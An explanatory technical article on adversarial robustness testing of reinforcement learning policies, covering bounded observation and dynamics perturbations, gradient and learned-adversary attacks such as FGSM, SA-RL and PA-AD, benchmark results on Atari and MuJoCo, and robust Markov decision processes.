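# Adversarial robustness testing of reinforcement learning policies under bounded perturbations

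## What is a bounded perturbation test of a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to collect more. A bounded perturbation test measures how much worse a trained policy performs over whole episodes when an adversary falsifies its observations, or changes how the environment responds to its actions, by no more than a fixed amount. The method grew out of work on image classifiers, where researchers found in the early 2010s that alterations too small to see could change a network's answer.

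### A walking robot with a tilt sensor

Suppose a four-legged robot has to walk forward at a commanded speed. Its true state at any moment includes the position and speed of every limb, how far the body leans, and how slippery the floor is. The policy receives only an observation, which consists of the joint angles and an estimate of the lean from a tilt sensor. Fifty times a second, the policy turns the latest observation into commands for the leg motors.

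The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, so that the earlier history adds nothing. Because the robot sees only part of its state, the strict name here is a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a rule for how states produce observations. The transition rule is what engineers call the dynamics. One run from start to end is a rollout, and its return is the discounted total reward

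$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot might earn reward for matching the commanded speed and lose some for straining its motors. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Now suppose the tilt sensor reads 3 degrees to the left while the robot stands level. The policy shifts the robot's weight to correct a lean that does not exist, which makes the robot lean to the right. The next reading contains that lean plus the sensor's next error. This is a closed loop because each action changes what the policy observes next. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one, but *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark paper, points out that in reinforcement learning a perturbation can change actions, future states and accumulated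 return.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases its adversary's 3-degree limit on measurements from a real walking robot. Compared with motion-capture recordings on a flat indoor floor, the robot's orientation estimate had peak errors of almost 3 degrees.

### Where the adversary acts, and how far it may go

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Rewards don't apply to a finished policy, since only training uses them, and rewriting the policy's weights is a different kind of sabotage. For the robot, that leaves a sensor that misreads, a motor that doesn't deliver the commanded torque, and a floor with less grip than expected. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*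 (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats the faulty motor as part of the dynamics, which makes sense because a command carried out wrongly and an environment that responds oddly to the right command look the same from the policy's side. The discussion from here on therefore covers perturbations to observations and dynamics.

A false tilt reading doesn't itself move the robot, so it does harm only if it changes the policy's action. A slippery patch changes the robot's next state whatever action the policy outputs.

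The perturbation set is the collection of all altered observations, or altered dynamics, from which the adversary may choose. A single number, the budget $\epsilon$, usually fixes its size. For observations the budget needs a way of measuring a change to a whole list of numbers, and two measures are common:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one number. A budget of 3 degrees on roll and pitch lets both be wrong by 3 degrees at once.
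- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under a budget of 3 degrees, roll and pitch cannot both be off by 3, because that error has length 4.2.

The choice of norm hardly matters for two angles, but it matters a great deal for an image with many thousands of pixels, because a change that is tiny in every pixel can still have a large $\ell_2$ norm. Either norm may have little to do with the errors real sensors make. For dynamics, the perturbation set is called an uncertainty set, and might be a range of floor friction or all sideways pushes up to a maximum force.

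In symbols, write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ with no perturbation, its clean performance, and $J(\pi, \nu)$ for its expected return when an adversary $\nu$ interferes at every step. The test asks for

$$J(\pi) - \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}(\epsilon)} J(\pi, \nu),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(\epsilon)$ contains every adversary that stays within the budget. For a neural network of any size nobody can usually compute that minimum exactly. A practical test reports the worst that some search turned up, and the true worst case may be lower still. Some testers turn the question round and look for the smallest budget at which the policy fails, which gives a figure in degrees or newtons that an engineer can compare with a sensor's data sheet.

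### Attackers and testers

The quality of the search depends partly on the adversary's access to the policy. A white-box adversary has the policy's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift with each small change of input. A black-box adversary does not have the weights, so it has to learn from the policy's behaviour or develop attacks on a substitute policy, which may not work on the original.

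Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and it can mislead, because the people who run these tests mostly own the policy already and use the adversary as a search tool. An attacker trying to topple the robot by falsifying its tilt readings would need to intercept the signal between the sensor and the policy fifty times a second, ideally with a copy of the weights, and would probably have more success pushing the robot over. Schott and colleagues make this case for white-box attacks in particular, since full knowledge of the policy is an idealized assumption about an attacker, but a developer looking for weak points has it. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a software tool for testing policies, accordingly group adversarial testing with methods that involve no attacker, such as searching for starting positions from which a policy fails. Their example is a spacecraft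 lander whose altimeter reads too high, so that it fires its thrusters too late.

The test shows that a harmful error exists within the limit, but not how often such an error would occur by chance. A sceptic can fairly object that sensor noise isn't chosen to cause failures. Shi and colleagues reply that a well-trained robot's failures sit in the long tail of a very large space of possible error sequences, which ordinary testing seldom reaches, and that an adversary limited to realistic errors finds them. This is a good argument if the limit is realistic.

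### Random variation and worst-case search

Roboticists already had a way of dealing with uncertainty called domain randomization, which varies the simulator at random during training so that the policy trains on many versions of the world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector purely on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They hypothesized that with enough variety, the real world would look like one more variation. The detector located real objects to about 1.5 centimetres. Others extended the method to physics, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists what engineers now commonly randomize: masses, friction, motor strength and delay, sensor bias and noise, and outside disturbances.

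Domain randomization differs from adversarial search in two ways. First, it is a training method, and *ROBOGATE* (2026), which maps where robot policies fail, notes that domain randomization does not systematically evaluate the finished policy. Second, it raises expected return over random draws, while adversarial search looks for the worst member of the set. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, connect the two by describing training against an adversary as domain randomization that optimizes the lower tail of the distribution instead of its mean.

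Even many random draws don't find the worst case. A small calculation, following the linear argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shows why.

Suppose a policy computes a score from 100 inputs by multiplying each by a weight and adding up, and that every weight is either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. Each input may be wrong by up to 0.05. The worst error pushes every input by the full 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign, so that each contributes $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ and the score moves by

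$$100 \times 0.005 = 0.5 .$$

Now draw each error at random, uniformly between $-0.05$ and $0.05$. Such an error has a standard deviation of $0.05/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.029$. The contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 \times 0.029 \approx 0.03 .$$

The worst case is about 17 times the typical random one. Even half the worst case is more than eight standard deviations from the mean, so a million random trials would almost certainly not reach it. The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the worst case grows in proportion to $n$ and the typical random case in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The robot's inputs also accumulate over time. Ten seconds of errors in roll, pitch and yaw, at fifty readings a second, come to 1,500 numbers.

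Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special type of adversarial attack because both expose a model's sensitivity to its inputs. This works as a definition, since a random error within the budget belongs to the perturbation set, but testing with random noise would understate the linear policy's worst case by a factor of 17.

Training with random noise can fall short for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that a network misclassified 89.4% of them. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. A larger network trained on adversarial images misclassified 17.9%.

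### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over a small enough neighbourhood it behaves much like one, and its gradient plays the part of the weights. That gives a much cheaper attack than the slow optimization that researchers had used before, and Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

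Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $J$ now stands for the loss, a number that rises as the network's output moves away from the desired answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to move each component of $x$ to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every component moves by the full budget. This gives the exact worst case when the score is linear. For a network, it approximates the worst case and takes one forward and one backward pass.

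Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. A policy has no correct label for the attack to use, so they assumed that the policy plays well and used its preferred action as $y$. One of their training algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the value of each action and always takes the one with the highest estimate, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For DQN policies, they converted the value estimates into probabilities and used these only to compute the attack.

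They trained policies with DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each policy's input was the last four frames as 84-by-84 greyscale images with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, or 28,224 values in total. For each game and algorithm they trained five policies and kept up to three of the best. They then perturbed the input and averaged the return over ten rollouts.

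All the policies were vulnerable. In many cases an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were affected most, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The attacks did even more damage when the budget instead limited the total change summed over all pixels, because the adversary could concentrate the change on a few of them. In Pong, this attack added a fake ball below the real one. The attacks also worked without access to the policy's weights. Perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed on one policy lowered the return of another trained for the same game, even with a different algorithm, though less than a white-box attack did.

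An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 steps, each about 0.004 wide, so a change of 0.001 is a quarter of one step. Huang and colleagues mention that the altered frames are identical to the originals once converted to that format, and offer this as evidence of how small an effective perturbation can be. But no ordinary camera could deliver such a perturbation, so the result shows the network's sensitivity and is only weak evidence of what could go wrong with camera input. The figures probably also understate the harm an attack could do, since the fast gradient sign method targets one decision at a time without accounting for the return, and stronger attacks exist.

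In independent work at the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with the fast gradient sign method on a Pong policy trained with A3C. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the score, and severe damage required 0.05. The fast gradient sign method succeeded at 0.001 and 0.005. The result covers only one game and one algorithm, but the gap is in the direction expected from the linear arithmetic.

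Kos and Song retrained a policy with random noise, and it became resistant to some gradient attacks, whereas the digit-recognition networks trained with noise had not. The size of the noise probably explains the difference, because random noise can substitute for an adversarial perturbation if it is much larger. Kos and Song used noise of up to 0.1, as much as a hundred times the budget of the attacks. On a linear score with as many inputs as their 42-by-42 images, random noise that large typically shifts the score by about as much as a worst-case perturbation of 0.001.

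Researchers still use the Atari games that Huang and colleagues chose. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a newer attack, which plans its perturbations as a sequence, on six games, including all four of theirs. Researchers also still use the fast gradient sign method as a baseline, for instance in *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark that scores policies over a range of perturbation budgets, with 1 meaning no loss in performance. On a simulated lunar lander, an undefended policy trained with the SAC algorithm scored 0.590 against a repeated version of the gradient attack. A policy trained with another algorithm, PPO, sometimes did better under small perturbations than without them, because it had barely learned to land. A drop in return is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the policy's performance without perturbations.

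## How is the most damaging observation error found?

The fast gradient sign method targets one decision at a time, and the error that most upsets the current action may not be the one that most reduces return over a whole rollout. To search for the most damaging errors, researchers needed a mathematical description of an adversary that interferes at every step of a closed loop. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) provided the description that most later attacks use.

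### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Their model is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\nu(s)$. The adversary must choose $\nu(s)$ from a perturbation set $B(s)$, which most experiments define by an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The policy draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the environment still transitions from $s$, as it did for the walking robot with the faulty tilt sensor.

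The model assumes that the policy would observe the full state if there were no adversary, although few real robots do. It also assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current true state, so the same state always produces the same false observation. A partially observable process also separates state from observation, but it generates observations from fixed probabilities, whereas the adversary picks the permitted observation that most harms one particular policy.

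Observation errors can reduce even an optimal policy's return to zero. Zhang and colleagues construct a problem with three states and two actions, where one action in each state earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the optimal policy earns a return of 100. If the adversary can show any state in place of any other, it can always show one that leads the policy to choose the wrong action, and the return falls to 0. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability earns 50 on average, whatever it observes. An adversary with this much freedom is unrealistic, but the example shows that worst-case performance cannot in general be inferred from performance without perturbations.

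### The equation for the optimal adversary

Hold the policy fixed, and write $\tilde V(s)$ for the return it can still expect from state $s$ when the optimal adversary interferes at every step. This value satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

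Only the policy uses the false observation $\tilde s$; the dynamics $P$ and the reward $R$ depend on the true state $s$. The fast gradient sign method leaves out the term $\gamma \tilde V(s')$, which accounts for the future reward lost by reaching a bad state while the interference continues.

A small example shows how much that term can matter. A robot comes to a fork where a detour earns 5 and a narrow plank earns 10 if the robot crosses it and −10 if it steps off. Under its policy, the robot heads for the plank with probability 0.6 and, once there, crosses safely with probability 0.8. Suppose that errors within the budget can shift either probability by up to 0.3, and that rewards are not discounted.

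With no adversary, the plank is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$, and the fork is worth $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5.6$. To find the optimal adversary, work backwards. On the plank, the adversary lowers the chance of crossing to 0.5, which makes the plank worth 0. At the fork, it should therefore send the robot towards the plank as often as it can:

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5 .$$

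At the fork, an attack that always suppresses the policy's preferred action would instead send the robot on the safe detour with probability 0.7, for a return of 3.5. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-step problem with the same structure to prove that suppressing the preferred action can fail to find the optimal adversary.

The fork has a last step to work back from. A walking robot's states recur, so its values depend on one another in a circle. The remedy is to start with any guess, such as 0 for every state, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the result. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. If $\mathcal{L}V$ stands for the result of putting $V$ into the right-hand side, then

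$$\max_s \big|(\mathcal{L}V_1)(s) - (\mathcal{L}V_2)(s)\big| \le \gamma \max_s \big|V_1(s) - V_2(s)\big| .$$

For any given state and false observation, the policy acts the same way under both guesses, so the rewards cancel. The updated values then differ by $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the differences between the guesses, and that average cannot exceed the largest difference. Taking the minimum over observations doesn't widen the gap, because two lists whose matching entries differ by at most $d$ have minima that differ by at most $d$. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, and all guesses converge to the same values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size.

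Each round has to try every permitted observation in every state and needs the transition probabilities. Researchers often run these tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose observation consists of 11 numbers. Dividing each number into even ten levels would give a hundred billion states.

### Why the search is itself reinforcement learning

The equation would look familiar to anyone who trains policies. Put a minus sign in front of the reward, turn the minimum into a maximum, and it becomes the standard equation for an optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent. In the adversary's Markov decision process, the "action" is the false observation $\tilde s$, and the reward is $-r$ whenever the policy earns $r$. The policy, being fixed, becomes part of the environment, so the transition rule is

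$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \tilde s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

A large penalty for any observation outside $B(s)$ keeps the adversary within its limit.

Standard theory shows that an optimal adversary always exists for a fixed policy and does not need to randomize. A tester can search for this adversary with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but with a neural network the algorithm may not find the optimum, and the search can be as hard as training the policy was.

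Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, compute the optimal adversary exactly for a small grid world. The policy has to reach a target while avoiding traps, and the adversary may report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. Without interference the policy reaches the target. Under the optimal adversary it repeatedly walks into a trap, and its losses grow without limit. The failure comes from choosing a route that is safe only if the policy knows its exact position. A neural network's sensitivity to its inputs cannot be the cause, because the policy is a table of states and actions.

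### Attacks on the current action

Exact solutions are infeasible to compute for larger problems, so most attacks simplify the search by optimizing over fewer future steps. Projected gradient descent targets only the current action. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, and after each step it moves any component outside the perturbation set back to the nearest permitted value. Against a policy with a few discrete actions, the usual objective is to make the preferred action less likely. The method needs the policy's weights but no training, and ten steps require ten forward and ten backward passes for each action the policy takes.

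This attack is sometimes enough. Zhang and colleagues tested a ten-step version on undefended DQN policies for Atari games, with a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel change by at most one brightness level. The score in Pong fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. In Freeway it fell from 34 to 0, and in BankHeist from 1,308 to 56. An attack that planned ahead could hardly have lowered these scores more, so researchers who wanted to compare attacks had to use smaller budgets.

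Robots usually have continuous actions, such as motor torques, for which "less of the preferred action" does not specify a direction. In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues proposed following the gradient of an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the policy's expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, to find a false observation that makes the policy choose a low-value action. Training often produces such a function, called a critic. Zhang and colleagues found an error in the original formula, which computed the action's value at the false observation, $Q(\tilde s, \pi(\tilde s))$. The action takes effect in the true state, so the correct quantity is $Q(s, \pi(\tilde s))$. The corrected attack was more successful.

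PPO, a very common algorithm, trains no such critic. It learns only the value $V(s)$ of being in a state. A tester can search for the observation with the lowest $V(\tilde s)$, but an observation that looks like a bad situation may not make the policy act badly. For example, if the observation suggests that a walking robot is about to fall, the policy may just take a careful step.

The maximal action difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, avoids the critic altogether. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's behaviour the most. For a policy that outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$ plus random noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the objective is

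$$\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde s)\big).$$

The gradient of this expression is zero at the true observation, where the difference is smallest, so ordinary gradient steps starting there would not change the observation. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step so the search can leave that point. The attack needs the policy's weights and, like projected gradient descent, takes a few gradient steps per action.

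Its justification is a theorem in the same paper, which bounds the loss of return by the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. The theorem guarantees that small changes do little harm, but it doesn't imply that large changes are very harmful. At the fork, a shift of 0.3 towards the plank and a shift of 0.3 towards the detour change the probabilities equally, yet one reduces the return far more than the other. A robot arm can also take very different actions and still reach its target by another path with no loss of return.

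### A value function made for the attack

The Robust Sarsa attack, from the same 2020 paper, restores some foresight. Its name comes from Sarsa, an old algorithm that learns from sequences of state, action, reward, state and action. The tester runs the finished policy without interference, records what happens, and trains a new action-value function on the record. The training minimizes

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i', a_i') - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 .$$

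The first sum makes the estimates consistent by pushing the value of each action toward the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what comes next. The second sum penalizes estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly. Without that penalty, the learned function may contain dips caused by network error, and following its gradient would lead an attack to those dips instead of to truly harmful actions.

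The trained function guides the same gradient search as Pattanaik and colleagues' critic. The tester needs the policy's weights to compute the gradient and enough rollouts to train the function. The main drawback is having to train the function repeatedly, because its quality depends on the training settings. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 functions for each policy and reported the most damaging one.

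The attack can still miss the most damaging action, because its value function measures how well the policy does if nobody interferes after the current action. At the fork, that function gives 6 for the plank and 5 for the detour, so the attack pushes the robot towards the detour. The return is 3.5, the same as for an attack on the preferred action. The plank is worse for the robot only because the adversary will act there too.

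### Training the adversary

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method, known as SA-RL, trains an adversary over whole rollouts, so it can learn to account for its own later perturbations. The adversary is a second neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation. The program clips that change to the perturbation set, the policy acts on the perturbed observation, and the environment advances one step. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. PPO trains the adversary over millions of such steps, as it would train a control policy.

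SA-RL counts as a black-box attack because it needs no gradients from the policy. It does need the true state and reward at every step, and it must be able to run the policy for as long as training takes, but a developer with a simulator can provide all of this.

In tests on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah, the Robust Sarsa attack typically made the robot stop with a small positive return. The SA-RL attack made the robots run backwards. Someone who had tested only with Robust Sarsa might have concluded that the worst outcome was a stalled robot.

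For each policy they tested, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and kept the strongest. Sun and colleagues later timed a single SA-RL adversary for HalfCheetah at 1.76 hours on one graphics card. At that rate, a search of this size would take roughly 180 to 350 hours for one policy.

### Choosing the action first

SA-RL is more severely limited when the policy acts on images. The Atari policies of the previous section receive 28,224 brightness values at a time, so an SA-RL adversary has to output that many numbers at every step. Reinforcement learning starts by trying outputs more or less at random, which here only adds faint noise to the picture and hardly affects the policy. The adversary's reward therefore barely changes from one attempt to the next, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

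Sun and colleagues got round this by splitting the task in two. An observation can only do harm by changing the action, so every attack on observations amounts to replacing the policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ with another, $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)$. The adversary can therefore decide which action it wants and leave the search for a suitable observation to an ordinary optimizer. They call the method PA-AD, for policy adversarial actor-director. The "director" is a learned adversary that names an action $\hat a$. The "actor" involves no learning, and solves

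$$\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \Big(\pi(\hat a \mid \tilde s) - \max_{a \neq \hat a} \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\Big),$$

which is a search for the observation that puts $\hat a$ furthest ahead of every other action. Sun and colleagues used a single step of the fast gradient sign method for this when they attacked undefended Atari policies. For continuous actions, the actor looks for the observation that brings the policy's output as close as possible to $\hat a$.

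An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses among at most 18 options, while SA-RL has to find 28,224 numbers. The actor always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows, so even an untrained director does about as much damage as the maximal action difference attack. An untrained SA-RL adversary does no more damage than random noise. The director has this smaller search only when there are fewer actions than observation values, and SA-RL would have the smaller one in a system with few sensors and many actions.

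If the policy chooses its actions at random from a distribution, the director proposes a direction in which to shift all the action probabilities, instead of naming one action, and the actor shifts them as far as it can in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal adversary always lies at the edge of what the budget permits, so nothing is lost by going to the limit. In the fork example, the best shift at each step is the full 0.3. They also prove that an optimal director yields an optimal adversary. In practice neither the learning nor the one-step optimizer is exact, so the proof supports the formulation of the problem but doesn't guarantee that any particular run finds an optimal adversary.

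The scheme relies on the actor being able to make the policy take whatever action the director chooses. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing a DQN policy for Pong with an image classifier of similar design. With a budget of 0.005, attacks targeting a randomly chosen wrong answer succeeded 15% of the time on the classifier and 100% on the policy. They attribute the difference to training, which teaches a classifier to score the right label well above the others but does not push a DQN's value estimates for different actions apart.

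Results on Atari games support the argument about size. Sun and colleagues gave both learned adversaries the same number of training steps against DQN policies. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, the policy scored 20 out of a possible 21 under SA-RL and −21 under PA-AD. In RoadRunner, a policy that normally scored about 46,000 still scored about 44,000 under SA-RL but 0 under PA-AD. Suppressing the preferred action gave −10 in Pong and about 17,000 in RoadRunner. Foresight helped less in Freeway, where the normal score of 34 fell to 9 under PA-AD and 12 under the short-sighted attack. The Pong budget is about a twentieth of one brightness step, so the caveat about cameras from Huang and colleagues' experiments applies even more strongly here.

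PA-AD needs the policy's weights as well as rollouts. It is somewhat faster than SA-RL, taking 3.76 hours instead of 4.88 to train an adversary against Ant.

### Attack strengths on four simulated robots

The clearest comparison uses four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. The table gives the average return of ordinary PPO policies over 50 rollouts. The last row comes from Sun and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues in 2021. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

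| Attack | Needs weights? | Trained per policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | No | Nothing | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic gradient | Yes | Nothing | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Maximal action difference | Yes | Nothing | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | 30 value functions | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
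| SA-RL | No | 100–200 adversaries | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | Yes | 50 adversaries | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

These figures are historical. The policies are small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and no robustness training. The budgets apply to normalized observations, so a budget of 0.15 doesn't translate directly into degrees or metres per second.

The order of the attacks is more informative than the individual numbers. From the maximal action difference attack downwards, attacks with more foresight produce lower returns, except on HalfCheetah, where SA-RL beats PA-AD. The gap there is 304, and the return under each attack varied by 200 to 300 between rollouts. PA-AD has its biggest advantage on Ant, where an observation has 111 numbers, compared with 11 or 17 in the other environments. This is expected from the argument about the size of the search. The critic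 gradient is a weaker attack than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which fits the objection that a dangerous-looking observation need not lead to a bad action.

SA-RL lowers the return further than Robust Sarsa on all four robots without using the policy's weights, so looking ahead seems to matter more here than access to the weights. The comparison is not quite fair, since SA-RL had more than three times as many attempts. Access does help attacks that don't look ahead. The Snooping attack, a black-box method published by Inkawhich and colleagues in 2019, trains an imitation of the policy on recorded behaviour and applies the maximal action difference attack to the imitation. It reduced Ant's return to 3,668, about twice the return left by the same attack using the real weights, although on HalfCheetah it lowered the return slightly further than the original attack.

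The numbers also depend on which policy is tested. The 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues used the same Walker2d task, budget and training algorithm, but the maximal action difference attack reduced the policy's return by only 3%, compared with 36% in the table. Robust Sarsa caused large losses both times, leaving 20% and 30% of the return. A tester who had used only the maximal action difference attack in 2020 would have wrongly concluded that the policy was robust.

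### Scoring an observation by the whole action distribution

SA-RL and PA-AD both pay for foresight with a separate training run. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, show that this run is unnecessary in principle. Their reasoning starts from the fact that the adversary's losses are exactly the policy's gains. Let $\tilde Q(s,a)$ be the return that the policy can expect after action $a$ if the worst interference continues from then on. The value to the adversary of showing $\tilde s$ in state $s$ is then

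$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, \tilde Q(s,a),$$

an average over the whole distribution of actions that the policy might take. Learning $\tilde Q$ is enough, and the adversary needs no value function of its own.

The formula resembles Robust Sarsa's, except that $\tilde Q$ accounts for later interference. At the fork, $\tilde Q$ is 0 for the plank and 5 for the detour, so the adversary correctly pushes the robot toward the plank.

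Nakanishi and colleagues also soften the minimum. Their adversary samples false observations from the perturbation set, favouring the harmful ones, while a penalty limits how far its choices depart from a uniform distribution. This makes the calculation manageable but the adversary somewhat weaker than the optimal one. They designed the method for training robust policies, where it avoids the extra rollouts that a separately trained adversary needs. If it were used as a test, its strength would depend on how accurately a network has learned $\tilde Q$, a weakness that SA-RL lacks.

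### Choosing when and where to interfere

So far the adversary has interfered at every step. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) considered an adversary that may interfere only at some steps. Their strategically timed attack perturbs the observation only at key decisions. They also tried to lure a policy into a state chosen in advance, using a generative model to help plan the attack.

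In the fork example, the damage can depend heavily on when the adversary interferes. If it interferes only on the plank, the robot still heads there with its usual probability of 0.6, and the return is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2$. This single error does more damage than the short-sighted attack, which interfered at both steps and left a return of 3.5. An error at the fork alone could lower the return only from 5.6 to 5.3. In general, timing matters because many states offer actions of nearly equal value, and in those states even a complete change of action barely lowers the return.

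The adversary's Markov decision process can also include a limit on the number of interventions. The state must then include how many remain, and the adversary must have the option of leaving the observation unchanged. Such a limit makes sense for testing how a policy copes with a sensor that drops out occasionally, but not for testing a miscalibrated sensor, which is wrong all the time.

The budget can vary across states, sensors and time. For instance, a camera's budget could grow at dusk. The Bellman equation holds without modification even if the set $B(s)$ is different in every state. Nearly all the experiments above still use one fixed $\epsilon$ for every state and component.

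Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose STAR, an attack that spreads a fixed budget unevenly over the components of the observation. They motivate it with a simulated four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot strayed a little but still arrived when the adversary spread its budget evenly over all the components. It ran into hazards and never reached the goal when the adversary concentrated the same budget on what the robot sensed in front of it. STAR learns a mask that picks out the components worth changing. It also rewards variety in the states the policy visits, to steer the policy into vulnerable ones.

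How much such a mask helps the attacker depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, leaving the rear sensors unperturbed allows larger perturbations to the front ones. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budgets of the MuJoCo table, it makes the attack harder to notice but doesn't allow larger perturbations elsewhere.

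## How are changes to the environment's dynamics designed as tests?

A test of changes to the dynamics, such as a slippery floor, a weak motor or a shove, must specify which transition rules the adversary may choose from and how often it may switch between them. How often it switches can matter as much as the size of the changes.

### The robust Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition rule $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of rules. Versions of it go back at least to 1973, but most current work builds on papers that Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published in 2005. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, states the problem as

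$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P),$$

where $J(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the rule $P$. Someone designing a robust policy has to solve the whole problem. A tester who already has a policy needs only the minimum. One way to build the set is to estimate the transition probabilities from data and let the adversary change each of them by up to $\epsilon$, with a smaller $\epsilon$ for transitions that the data cover well.

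Even for a fixed policy, the minimum return can be intractable to compute. Grand-Clément's proof amounts to a puzzle about a traveller who moves between $n$ towns along one-way roads. The traveller starts at home and earns 1 for each day spent there and nothing elsewhere. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. To keep the return low, the adversary must keep the traveller away from home as long as possible. The lowest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which the adversary can achieve only if some route visits every town once before returning home. Computing the adversary's best choice would therefore show whether such a route exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient general algorithm.

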